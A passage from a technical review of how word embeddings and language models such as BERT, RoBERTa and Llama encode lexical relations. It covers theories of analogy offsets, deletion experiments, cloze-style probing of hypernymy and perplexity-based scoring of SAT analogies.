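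*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) addresses why offsets can solve analogies when word vectors fit PMI only loosely. When the researchers trained vectors to match PMI, the average error was 17%. The gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question is typically small, so an error that large should make the test fail. Their model assumes that a topic drifts slowly through the vector space as text is generated, and that a word is more likely to appear when the topic points in a direction similar to the word's vector. It also assumes that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Given these assumptions and matching co-occurrence ratios, they show that compressing the data into low-dimensional vectors removes most of the noise. Each context word supplies one noisy equation for the offset, and a vocabulary of 68,430 words gives far more equations than dimensions,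 so the errors largely cancel out. With 300 dimensions, the relative error falls by a factor of roughly fifteen.

Their own vectors were spread almost evenly by the measures they used. But Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments which found that word2vec vectors generally are not. A perfectly even spread would also require the main components of the PMI table to be equally strong, and in real text their strengths vary widely. The model also takes the matching ratios as given.

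Ethayarajh and colleagues drop the drifting topic and the even spread. Besides an exact fit to the counts, they assume that the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors and that every word turns up near itself at the same rate. It follows that the distance between two word vectors depends on how often the two words appear together. In a perfect analogy every pair must therefore have the same value of

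PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

which they call the co-occurrence shifted PMI. They checked this on the Google set, where the value varied little among capitals, which the offset method solved well, and a lot among currencies, which it mostly got wrong. Across the 14 relations, the correlation between this variance and accuracy was −0.70. That is fair support, although fourteen relations are not many, and the predicted link between distance and co-occurrence was only moderate in real vectors, with a correlation of 0.50.

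Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, tried to explain why the predicted point lands near the right word. They call two sets of words paraphrases if the same words tend to appear around them. On their account, king − man + woman lands near queen because {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen}, meaning that passages containing both "king" and "woman" have much the same vocabulary as passages containing both "man" and "queen". They prove that the difference between the predicted point and "queen" consists of a paraphrase error and terms for how strongly the words in each set are associated with one another. The proof assumes that every small set of words appears together somewhere in the text, and that additive relations between PMI scores still hold after compression. It doesn't assume that vectors are evenly spread or that word and context vectors match.

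The paraphrase theory did badly when Fournier and Dunbar tested it on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets it needs for the BATS analogies appeared together within a five-word window, yet word2vec vectors trained with the same window did as well on BATS as expected. For the analogies they could check, they ranked the supposed paraphrase against about 100 million other word pairs, and its average rank was no better than 727,000th for any relation. The theory might do better on a larger corpus, since theirs was small and had so few passages per pair that the comparison is noisy. But the vectors evidently solved analogies without the co-occurrences that, according to the theory, they rely on.

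A simpler explanation came from Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They describe each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, feminine or not, noun or not. Each attribute affects which words appear nearby, and it does so independently of the others:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × (one factor for each attribute)

The factor for an attribute depends only on whether words i and j have it. King and queen differ in one attribute, gender, so all the other factors cancel in the ratio p(w|king)/p(w|queen). This ratio depends only on the gender of w, so the model implies the same ratio for man and woman. PMI works better than the raw ratios because taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A word's vector then becomes a sum of contributions from its attributes, and changing one attribute always adds the same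 offset.

The model unrealistically assumes that every combination of attributes has a word. Korchinski and colleagues therefore simulated a vocabulary with 12 attributes, deleted 85% of the words at random, and added noise to the counts. The analogies still worked well. They acknowledge that the model does not account for words with several senses, such as "bank", or for attributes nested inside one another.

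| Account | What it assumes | Does it explain why the ratios match? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | A drifting topic, evenly spread vectors | No | Real vectors are not evenly spread |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | An exact fit, context vectors that copy word vectors | No | Real vectors fit the counts only roughly |
| Allen and Hospedales | Every small set of words appears together somewhere | Yes, through paraphrases | Most of the word sets never appear together in a modest corpus |
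| Korchinski and colleagues | Independent attributes | Yes, through shared attributes | Many words and relations don't reduce to such attributes |

### Deleting the examples

If shared contexts produce the offsets, a model should be able to complete "Paris is to France as Lisbon is to ___" even if it has never seen Lisbon and Portugal in the same sentence. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this directly. They started with a web corpus of 3 billion words and set aside a fifth of its sentences as a reserve. Then, for each of 26 relations in the Google set and BATS, they made four altered versions of the rest:

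- In the first, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a test pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal.
- In the second, they did the same but replaced each deleted sentence with two from the reserve, one containing each word, so that both words stayed about as common as before.
- In the third, they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, including Lisbon with Madrid or Lisbon with Japan.
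- In the fourth, they made those larger deletions and added replacements.

They trained new word2vec vectors on each version and ran the standard offset test, excluding the input words from the possible answers. Average accuracy on the Google relations was 51.9% with the original text, 43.9% with the pairs replaced and 42.7% with the larger replacement. On BATS it was 18.3%, 16.4% and 16.0%. Results for some individual relations follow.

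| Relation | Example | Original text | Pairs replaced | Any two words replaced | Any two words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | Oman:Muscat | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% | 30.1% |
| US cities and states | Dallas:Texas | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Male and female | king:queen | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% | 69.8% |
| People and occupations | Plato:philosopher | 45.1% | 42.1% | 34.9% | 12.0% |
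| Hypernyms of animals | cat:feline | 9.6% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Other hypernyms | plum:fruit | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Parts | day:hour | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact synonyms | child:kid | 27.8% | 25.8% | 27.5% | 26.6% |
| Opposites with two values | before:after | 27.6% | 27.6% | 35.1% | 28.6% |

For most relations, deleting the pairs made little difference. In the last two columns, accuracy on occupations fell to 12.0% when the researchers removed sentences without replacing them, but only to 34.9% when they replaced them. Most of the drop therefore came from having less text about people such as Plato, rather than from losing sentences where "Plato" appears with "philosopher". Results on Wikipedia were similar, with the Google average falling from 59.0% to 52.0% when the pairs were deleted.

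Direct co-occurrence does matter for facts about places. When the vectors were trained without the pairs, accuracy on capitals fell by a third and accuracy on US cities by nearly half. For Australia:Canberra::Spain:?, these vectors ranked Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth, so their top answers were still large Spanish cities but not the capital.

The researchers could delete only the pairs on their lists. The Google list covers most of the world's well-known capitals, so very little of that relation was left in the text. But a list of 50 hypernym pairs is a tiny sample of a relation with many thousands. Deleting the pair "plum" and "fruit", for example, leaves sentences that link "fruit" to fruits not on the list. It is therefore fair to call this a test without examples of the relation for capitals, but not for hypernymy.

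The other limit is that the offset test rewards closeness as well as consistent offsets. A model could keep most of its accuracy because "queen" still lies near "king", even if the offsets had become less regular. Chiang and colleagues plotted capitals and countries before and after the deletions and found the lines between them largely preserved, but Schluter's warning about such plots applies here too.

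The attribute model also gives a reason to expect the offsets to survive. In a vocabulary of 256 words with eight attributes, the table of PMI scores has 65,536 cells, and the pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of them. Setting those cells to zero barely changes the main components of the table, because the other cells determine them. Korchinski and colleagues then did the same with real counts from Wikipedia and again found only a small loss of accuracy. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reached the related conclusion that the arrangement of the vectors survives large changes to the counts because many words determine it together.

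### Whether this amounts to knowing the relation

Sceptics who say that offsets reflect "only co-occurrence" are right about static embeddings if they mean shared contexts, since word2vec learns from nothing else. They are mostly wrong if they mean direct co-occurrence, where the related words appear near each other. Researchers still disagree about whether a pattern of shared contexts can count as relational knowledge.

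One view is that an offset derived from co-occurrence can encode a relation, because encoding a relation amounts to capturing a difference in context that many pairs share. The ratio condition describes such a difference, in which the words that appear near "king" differ from those near "queen" in the same way that the words near "man" differ from those near "woman". Allen and Hospedales similarly define an analogy as two pairs that the same change of context transforms into each other. Chiang and colleagues also lean towards this view, suggesting that the vector for Madrid carries features such as being a busy European city with government buildings, and that the relation can be inferred from such features. The vectors also handle pairs that never appeared together in training, which a memorised list could not do.

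The opposing view is that the offset is a by-product of topic and type. Madrid and Spain share a topic, since both appear near words such as "Spanish", but one is a city and the other a country. Adding the offset to "Spain" keeps the topic and changes the type from country to city, without using the fact that Madrid is the capital. Word2vec could hardly learn that fact as a statement anyway, because it ignores the order of neighbouring words. "Rome is the capital of Italy" and the false "Italy is the capital of Rome" give it almost the same evidence.

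Which view fits better depends on the relation. A word and its feminine counterpart differ in little more than one attribute, so for king and queen the two views are nearly the same, and it seems reasonable to say that the vectors encode the relation. For capitals, the by-product view fits better, because Barcelona and Valencia are the answers one would expect from topic and type alone. But it doesn't explain why the vectors still found the right capital in about a third of the questions after the pairs were removed. Words such as "parliament" and "embassy" probably help to separate capitals from other cities.

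Hypernymy is harder to describe as a change in attributes. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges nouns in a tree of hypernyms. They found that words closer together in the tree co-occur more often, and proved that when this holds, the strongest components of the word vectors divide the tree from the top down. In a tree of living things, for example, one component separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Word2vec vectors showed this pattern, as did the vectors that Gemma 2B, a causal model, uses to predict the next word.

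Each branch of the tree has its own components, which could explain why offsets do so badly on hypernyms even though the vectors clearly reflect the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart conclude that a model can have a hierarchical geometry without any mechanism specific to hierarchy. Their theory also starts from distance in the tree, which is the same from robin to bird as from bird to robin, so any information about which word is more general has to come from how the vectors vary with depth.

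## Asking a model to fill in the blank

With static embeddings, researchers can do little except compare vectors. BERT and later models take whole sentences as input, so a researcher can write "A robin is a ___" and see which words the model predicts for the blank. The sentence specifies the relation and its direction, which a similarity score can't do. Psychologists give people the same exercise, called a cloze test.

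The model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The researcher sorts the words by probability and compares the top of the ranking with a gold list of answers that count as correct. The strictest score is the share of prompts for which the top-ranked word is on the gold list. Some studies also count a prompt as correct if a gold answer is among the first five or ten words.

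### LAMA

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) made this method popular with LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a test introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They took facts from existing databases, each with a head, a relation and a tail, and wrote one sentence template per relation, such as "___ was born in ___" with the person's name filled in. The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts about 41 relations from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. Each model chose its answers from the same set of about 21,000 words. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, did best. The table compares it with a baseline that always gives the most common tail for each relation in the test.

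| Type of relation | Number of relations | Most common answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as capitals | 2 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one, such as birthplaces | 23 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many, such as diplomatic relations | 16 | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| All | 41 | 22.0% | 32.3% |

BERT clearly captured some information about capitals, but on many-to-many relations it barely beat the baseline, which ignores the head. Its wrong answers were usually of the right type. Given a prompt for Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace, it ranked five Italian cities at the top, with Rome and the correct answer, Florence, almost tied. Matching the type of answer, with some help from the Italian-sounding name, would produce this pattern.

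Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT had trained on Wikipedia, where many of LAMA's facts appear, and might have learned from co-occurrence which tails go with which heads, without "understanding" the sentences. They also argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different template might bring out a fact that theirs had missed. Later researchers found evidence for both points, so a LAMA score can overstate or understate a model's knowledge.

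Some LAMA questions contain their own answers, such as "London Jazz Festival is located in ___". *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that removing the easy-to-answer questions lowered BERT's accuracy from 32.5% to 23.3% on the Wikidata facts and from 11.4% to 5.7% on a smaller set about births and deaths.

### What is a robin?

Most early work on relations between ordinary words was about hypernymy in BERT. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT sentences like "A robin is a ___", using 18 nouns and nine categories from a 1983 psychology experiment. BERT-large named the category on its first guess for 44% of the nouns, and the smaller BERT-base for 39%. All the wrong first guesses repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", and the right category was among the first five guesses for every noun.

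Ettinger then added the word "not" and compared the probabilities of a true and a false ending. After "A robin is not a", both models gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree", and they also ranked the false ending higher for every other noun. This suggests that the models predicted "bird" because of its association with "robin", and that the rest of the sentence had little effect.

The negation result needs careful interpretation because BERT learned to predict what people write, and people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. In the 1983 experiment, people's brain responses in the first half-second also failed to adjust to "not", even though people know what the sentence means. On a small extra set of negative sentences that someone might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", BERT-large preferred the true ending every time. Ettinger thinks the likely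 reason is that such statements are more common in the training data.

Eighteen nouns is also a very small sample. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) kept the nine categories but collected 576 nouns, each with a single sense in WordNet. When BERT could answer with any word, its first guess was the listed category for only 23% of these nouns, compared with 39% and 44% in Ettinger's test. The listed category was among its first five guesses for 49% of the nouns.

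Many nouns have several correct hypernyms, so Ravichander and colleagues also made BERT choose among the nine categories. They then repeated the test with plurals, changing "A robin is a ___" to "Robins are ___", because a model that has captured the relation between robins and birds should pass both versions.

| Method | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, full sentence | 67.5% | 44.1% |
| BERT, noun and blank only ("robin ___") | 30.6% | 39.8% |
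| Nearest category in word2vec | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Most common category | 22.9% | 22.9% |

BERT got both the singular and plural prompts right for only 36.6% of the nouns. It completed "A car is a" with "vehicle" but "cars are" with "trees". Picking the category whose word2vec vector is nearest to the noun's, with no sentence at all, came within seven points of BERT on singulars and beat it by more than ten on plurals. Giving BERT the full sentence instead of the bare noun raised its score by 37 points on singulars but only 4 on plurals. One possible reason is that people seldom write "cars are vehicles", so the plural prompt resembles little in the training text.

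When a pair had appeared in Wikipedia in the form "X is a Y", BERT chose the right category 78% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues suspect that BERT was largely memorising its training text. But such pairs are probably also more familiar in general, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. A later section covers the classifier that the same researchers trained on BERT's vectors.

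### How much depends on the wording

Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, suspected that short prompts failed to reveal some of what BERT had learned. They tested BERT-base on 863 nouns from 25 categories, using prompts with different wording. Its first guess was correct between 16% and 52% of the time, depending on the prompt.

| Prompt | Correct first guess |
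|---|---|
| A robin is a type of ___ | 16.2% |
| A robin is a ___ | 30.3% |
| My favourite ___ is a robin | 35.7% |
| A hand-written sentence about the noun, then "A robin is a ___" | 42.5% |
| A ___, such as a robin | 48.3% |
| A robin is a ___. So is a hawk. | 51.7% |

The last prompt reached 57.4% accuracy when Hanna and Mareček ignored answers that repeated the noun. They had taken its second noun from the same category as the first, which gave the model part of the answer. When they picked the second noun automatically, as the first noun's nearest neighbour in fastText, accuracy was 41.2%.

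The explicit "type of" prompt did worst, which is odd if BERT understands the phrase. For the colour mauve, it produced "wine", "coffee" and "grape". The "such as" prompt did better than its score suggests. Hanna and Mareček checked by hand 100 of its answers that had been marked wrong and found 35 acceptable, including "felony" for embezzlement. They also thought the sentence "My favourite crime is embezzlement" was unlikely to appear in the training text, so BERT probably wasn't recalling it. But an association between "crime" and "embezzlement" would be enough to give the right answer.

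Other answers came from the template. On a harder set of 1,500 words, the "favourite" prompt produced "word" as the top answer for 305 of them. This is prompt bias, in which the template favours certain answers regardless of the head. *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT* (Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2020) reports that BERT completed "The color of the ___ is" with "yellow" for banana, avocado and carrot, and with "white" for tomato and kiwi. A test on bananas alone would therefore suggest that BERT knew their colour.

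The article before the blank, "a" or "an", is another clue. After "A hammer is a", BERT-large predicted "hammer", "tool" and "weapon", while after "A hammer is an" it predicted "object", "instrument" and "axe". Ravichander and colleagues chose the article to fit the correct answer, so the "an" in "A moth is an ___" ruled out "bird".

*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this work, describes two further problems. Kassner and Schütze, among others, found in 2020 that BERT's accuracy on LAMA questions drops sharply when researchers negate the question or put an irrelevant statement before it (called "mispriming"). Others, including a different Cao and colleagues in 2021, found that BERT can guess answers from shallow cues in the wording or from quirks of the test set. Training with explicit facts made models much more robust to changes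 to the question, so the weakness was not inherent in the architecture.

Naming the relation in a prompt can also let a model find the answer without representing the relation. In "The capital of Italy is ___", the word "capital" favours capital cities and "Italy" favours Italian cities, and Rome fits both. Bouraoui and colleagues tried "The capital of Macintosh is ___", and BERT ranked "Apple" third, after "macintosh" and "mac". Macintosh has no capital, so these answers can only reflect what is associated with Macintosh. Analogy questions avoid this problem by giving an example pair instead of naming the relation.

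### Consistency across paraphrases

A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer however the question is worded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 templates for 38 of the LAMA relations, about nine per relation. "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should give the same television network. They let the models choose only among the possible tails for each relation, which makes the task easier. They measured consistency on the 31 relations where each head has one right answer.

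For BERT-large, two paraphrases gave the same answer 61% of the time. Its accuracy depended heavily on how strictly one counts:

| What counts as knowing the fact | BERT-large |
|---|---|
| Right on every paraphrase | 29.5% |
| Right on LAMA's original template | 48.1% |
| Right on at least one paraphrase | 65.7% |

The last row supports the lower-bound argument, because a single template missed many facts that another one recovered. But a model with nine attempts at a short list of answers is also more likely to be right by luck. The first row is the safer measure of stable knowledge, and it is not far above the 23.1% scored by always giving the most common answer. Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT to give matching answers to paraphrases, and its consistency improved on relations not included in that training.

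### Better prompts

If the wording matters so much, researchers can look for better wording. In 2020, Jiang and others proposed asking each question in several ways and combining the answers. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) found that including a few worked examples in the prompt raised scores sharply.

Bouraoui and colleagues used BERT to help choose templates. They began with known pairs, such as Paris and France, and collected Wikipedia sentences that mention both words. They removed the pair from each sentence to make a template, and kept the templates in which BERT, given one word of another known pair, could often fill in the other. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a new pair makes a true sentence.

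This last step makes the test stricter than filling in a blank. For every true pair there were five false ones, including the same pair reversed and heads with the wrong tail. Both changes help distinguish capturing a relation from using a shortcut. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted pairs that are true with the share of true pairs that the model accepts. Accepting everything would score about 29. The comparison method learns from the same example pairs but uses word2vec vectors. DiffVec is another collection of word pairs, with 36 relations.

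| Relation | BERT with mined sentences | Word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals (Google set) | 89.5 | 78.1 |
| Currencies (Google set) | 93.6 | 82.3 |
| Hypernyms of animals (BATS) | 71.8 | 63.6 |
| Other hypernyms (BATS) | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| Hypernyms (DiffVec) | 54.3 | 73.6 |
| Parts (BATS) | 58.2 | 49.5 |
| Meronyms (DiffVec) | 47.5 | 64.6 |

A single hand-written template, "___ is the capital of ___", scored only 51.4 on capitals, although its comparison with the mined version is not strict because the mined version combines many sentences. Better prompts therefore recover more, and BERT seems to contain more facts about the world than word vectors do. The results for hypernymy and meronymy are mixed, and Bouraoui and colleagues judged the two methods to be roughly equal.

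The gain on capitals is also hard to attribute to relational knowledge alone, because some of the mined sentences never mention capitals. One is about a tour that a US embassy arranged, which hints at the relation because embassies are usually in capitals. Such a sentence tests whether the pair fits a typical situation for the relation, and the further training could have taught BERT to use such clues. Ravichander and colleagues raised a similar worry about hand-written templates, which may suit a relation so well that a model only has to match the pattern.

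### Six relations, with people for comparison

Until recently, few of these studies measured how well people do on the same prompts. In 2024, Cao and colleagues did so for six relations: hypernymy, hyponymy, meronymy, holonymy, antonymy and synonymy. They wrote 40 templates, four to nine per relation, and filled them with nouns to make 10,507 prompts. They recruited 48 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and four people answered each prompt with up to five words. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

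Every prompt ends with the blank so that causal models can fill it. When an article comes before the blank, the researchers ran the prompt with both "a" and "an" and combined the results according to how common each article is in American English. They built the gold lists from existing collections of word pairs and expanded them with WordNet, so a noun had 8.9 accepted hypernyms on average but only 1.1 antonyms.

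The first measure, soundness, is the share of first answers that are on the gold list. If a model's first answer for "robin" is right on four of the seven hypernymy templates, "robin" scores 4/7, or 0.57. Soundness for hypernymy is the average score over all its nouns. People scored 0.90 on antonymy and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the other relations. The best model on antonymy, the smaller Llama, scored 0.57. On the other relations, the best models typically scored around 0.30, in most cases less than half the human level.

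These averages include scores from some clumsy templates, such as "a wall belongs to constituents of a ___". The next table shows the highest score any model reached with a single template.

| Relation | Best score | Model | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.86 | Llama 3 8B | the word X has an opposite meaning of the word ___ |
| Synonymy | 0.65 | Llama 3 70B | the word X has a similar meaning as the word ___ |
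| Hypernymy | 0.47 | RoBERTa-large | X is a type of ___ |
| Holonymy | 0.45 | Llama 3 70B | X belongs to parts of ___ |
| Hyponymy | 0.39 | RoBERTa-large | X, such as ___ |
| Meronymy | 0.33 | RoBERTa-large | parts of X include ___ |

Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores overstates how well the models do. Even so, the results show that much of the gap on synonymy came from the templates, while the gap on meronymy was harder to remove. The best wording also differs between models. "Type of" was RoBERTa-large's best prompt for hypernymy but the worst in Hanna and Mareček's test of BERT-base.

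Which type of model did better depended on the direction of the relation. Llama did somewhat better than the masked models on hypernymy and holonymy, where the answer is the broader category or the whole. On hyponymy and meronymy, the best masked model beat the best Llama model by 0.10 and 0.12, despite being far smaller. Cao and colleagues connect this difference to the finding that causal models which learn "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A". The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an average soundness only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the 8-billion-parameter one.

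### Telling relations apart

Soundness depends only on a model's first answer. Cao and colleagues designed a second measure, distinguishability, to test whether a model separates the relation in the prompt from other relations. For the prompt "a wall is a part of a ___", the gold lists have "building" and "house" as holonyms (wholes) of "wall", "partition" as a hypernym and "arch" as a meronym. Suppose one model ranks the four words as building, house, partition, arch, and another as building, arch, partition, house. Both have a correct first answer, but only the first model ranks both holonyms above the other words.

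We can measure this using each word's position divided by the length of the list. In the first ranking, the holonyms are at 0.25 and 0.50, an average of 0.375, and "partition" is at 0.75. The difference, 0.375, measures how well the model separates holonymy from hypernymy. In the second ranking, the holonyms average 0.625, so the difference is 0.125. "Arch" is at 0.50, ahead of the holonym average, so its difference is negative and counts as zero. The actual measure averages the positions over all nouns and templates before subtracting.

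Six relations, each compared with the other five, give 30 ordered pairs. Cao and colleagues counted how many pairs scored above a threshold and averaged that count over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average was 21.3 pairs for people and between 7.5 (BERT-base) and 12.3 (the larger Llama) for the models. This average equals the sum of the 30 scores, so 21.3 means that people's mean score was 0.71, not that they failed on nine pairs. People scored above 0.5 on every pair, while the models' mean scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

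Antonymy was the exception, with all the models putting antonyms first when the prompt called for them. The masked models also ranked antonyms too high when the prompt called for something else. For "an answer is similar to a ___", people gave "response", "reply" and "solution", while five of the six models put "question" first. Cao and colleagues suggest that the cause is direct co-occurrence, since opposites often appear together in phrases such as "day or night". That is plausible, but they tested only how common the individual words were, which had little connection with the scores.

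The causal models confused antonyms with other words less often, but they had trouble separating hyponyms from hypernyms, with scores below 0.20. They got the direction wrong, since both lists contain words from the same branch of the taxonomy and only the prompt indicates whether to give a more specific or a more general word. People also found some pairs hard to separate, especially synonyms and hypernyms.

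### What a bare blank leaves out

Cao and colleagues told their human participants to answer with single nouns but gave the models only the unfinished sentence, so the comparison was not quite even. The larger Llama ranked "but" above "question" as a continuation of "an answer is similar to a", and the smaller one ranked "in" second. These are poor answers but not absurd continuations of a text. For 22.3% of the prompts, none of BERT-large's top-ranked words was on any gold list. That was the lowest rate among the models, compared with 3.8% for people. Some of the difference is probably because the models weren't told what kind of answer to give.

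The gold lists also omit some reasonable answers. People and all six models gave "university" as the whole that a professor is part of, but the scoring counted it as wrong.

Most of these tests also accept only answers that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. Petroni and colleagues chose this limit because longer answers require extra settings that would obscure the result. This restriction excludes many names and technical terms, so the tests mostly cover common words, which a model is most likely to know. *BEAR* (2024) criticises LAMA for the single-token limit and for relying on masked prediction, and offers a test that works for both masked and causal models.

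The models in these studies date from 2018 to 2024, and the prompts gave them no instructions. The results are therefore good evidence that BERT's successes on hypernymy were fragile, but weaker evidence about current models, which people normally question directly. In the study by Liu and colleagues, raters slightly preferred analogies by recent models to those by people, which suggests that the large gap Cao and colleagues found may not hold for newer models that can follow instructions.

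## Scoring analogies with a language model

An analogy question gives an example pair, so it doesn't have to name the relation the way a fill-in-the-blank prompt usually does. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to ask a pretrained model such questions without further training. The questions are multiple-choice, so the model only has to give the right pair a better score than the wrong ones, rather than produce an answer. This allows answers longer than a single token.

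One SAT question used by Ushio and colleagues asks which pair is most like word:language, with the choices paint:portrait, poetry:rhythm, note:music, tale:story and week:year. The answer is note:music, since notes make up music much as words make up language. Weeks also make up a year, but the resemblance is looser. They think SAT questions are hard largely because they require such fine distinctions between pairs with the same broad relation.

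### From a pair to a score

The method puts the query pair and each candidate into a template, such as "word is to language as note is to music". This gives five sentences for the question above. The model scores each one, and the method picks the candidate with the best score.

The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a causal model and a sentence of m tokens, it is

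perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σ log P(token j | the tokens before it) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A lower perplexity is better. The 2021 paper omits the division by m from this formula, but *RelBERT* (2023), which uses the same method, includes it. Without the division, candidates with long or rare words would tend to score worse because they split into more tokens.

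For a masked model such as BERT, the researchers hide each token in turn and compute the probability the model gives it based on the other tokens. Putting these probabilities into the perplexity formula gives the pseudo-perplexity.

### Correcting for words that are likely anyway

Perplexity measures how natural the whole sentence is, so a candidate can win just because its words are common or fit the topic. Ushio and colleagues therefore tried a score modelled on PMI. It compares how likely the candidate's tail is after its own head with how likely that tail is after any head:

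score = log P(tail | query, head) − α × log P(tail | query)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 there is no correction, and at α = 1 the score is the PMI of the candidate's two words, given the query. One can also compute the score in the other direction, from tail to head. The two directions give different scores unless α = 1, so the researchers combined them or picked one.

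To estimate the probabilities, they treated the available words as the only possible ones. Five heads and five tails make 25 sentences, including odd ones such as "word is to language as tale is to music". The first probability is the sentence's share of the total perplexity of the five sentences with the same head. The second is the share of the total perplexity of all 25 sentences that comes from the five with the same tail. Both shares are given a minus sign because low perplexity means a plausible word. A negative number has no logarithm, so the example below takes the logarithm of the share and then changes the sign of the result.

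Their third score did best overall. It keeps the perplexity of the whole sentence and corrects it for both words of the candidate. Ranking candidates by this score is the same as ranking them by

corrected perplexity = perplexity / (T^α₁ × H^α₂)

where T is the average perplexity of the five sentences with the same tail, H is the average for the five with the same head, and α₁ and α₂ set the strength of each correction.

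The perplexities in the next table are invented. The last column uses 0.2 for both corrections, the setting that worked best for RoBERTa on SAT questions.

| Candidate | Perplexity | T (same tail) | H (same head) | PMI-style ratio, α = 1 | Corrected perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paint:portrait | 50 | 80 | 70 | 1.75 | 8.9 |
| poetry:rhythm | 45 | 80 | 60 | 1.67 | 8.3 |
| note:music | 32 | 60 | 65 | 1.90 | 6.1 |
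| tale:story | 30 | 40 | 60 | 1.25 | 6.3 |
| week:year | 40 | 60 | 65 | 1.52 | 7.7 |

Plain perplexity selects tale:story, while both corrected scores select note:music. "Story" has a low perplexity after every head because it fits the topic of words and language, so its low score after "tale" is weak evidence of a relation between the two words. The PMI-style ratio accounts for this. The five sentences with "note" as head have a total perplexity of 325, of which the one ending in "music" contributes 32, or 9.8%. Across all 25 sentences, those ending in "music" contribute 18.75%. The share for "music" is therefore 1.90 times smaller after "note" than overall, while the share for "story" is only 1.25 times smaller after "tale" than overall.

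The example also shows how much depends on the settings. If both corrections are below about 0.13, tale:story wins again.

### Eight ways to write the same analogy

If a:b::c:d is a valid analogy, then swapping the two pairs gives another valid one, c:d::a:b, and so does swapping the middle words, a:c::b:d. Repeating these two moves produces eight valid orders:

| Keeps the original pairs together | Mixes the pairs |
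|---|---|
| word:language::note:music | word:note::language:music |
| note:music::word:language | language:music::word:note |
| language:word::music:note | note:word::music:language |
| music:note::language:word | music:language::note:word |

Four words can be arranged in 24 orders, of which 8 keep the analogy valid and 16 do not. One invalid order is word:language::music:note, which reverses only one pair.

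Ushio and colleagues calculated a candidate's final score as its score on the valid orders minus β times its score on the invalid ones, where β is another adjustable number. For each group, they could use the average, highest or lowest score, or the score of a single order.

Subtracting the scores of invalid orders should penalise a model that scores "music is to note" as highly as "note is to music", but the choice of invalid order made no consistent difference. Among the valid orders, the original usually worked best and those that mix the pairs worked worst, even though all eight are logically equivalent. This is to be expected of models trained on ordinary text, where "word is to note" is an odd comparison.

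### The results

The researchers tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and the largest GPT-2 on five sets of questions. One is the SAT set that Turney collected. Two more, U2 and U4, come from an educational website, and U4 goes up to the level of the admission test for US graduate schools. The others are the Google set and BATS, which the researchers turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. They used about a tenth of each set to choose the settings and the rest for testing.

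The static embeddings chose the candidate whose offset was most similar to the query's. The PMI baseline chose the candidate whose two words had the highest PMI in Wikipedia, regardless of the query.

| Method | SAT | U2 | U4 | Google | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| PMI, ignoring the query | 23.3% | 32.9% | 39.1% | 57.4% | 42.7% |
| word2vec | 41.8% | 40.4% | 39.6% | 93.2% | 63.8% |
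| fastText | 47.8% | 43.0% | 40.7% | 96.6% | 72.0% |
| BERT, plain perplexity | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.0% | 80.8% | 61.5% |
| BERT, tuned | 41.8% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 88.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-2, plain perplexity | 35.9% | 41.2% | 44.9% | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-2, tuned | 56.7% | 50.9% | 49.5% | 95.2% | 81.2% |
| RoBERTa, plain perplexity | 42.4% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 90.8% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa, tuned | 53.4% | 58.3% | 57.4% | 93.6% | 78.4% |

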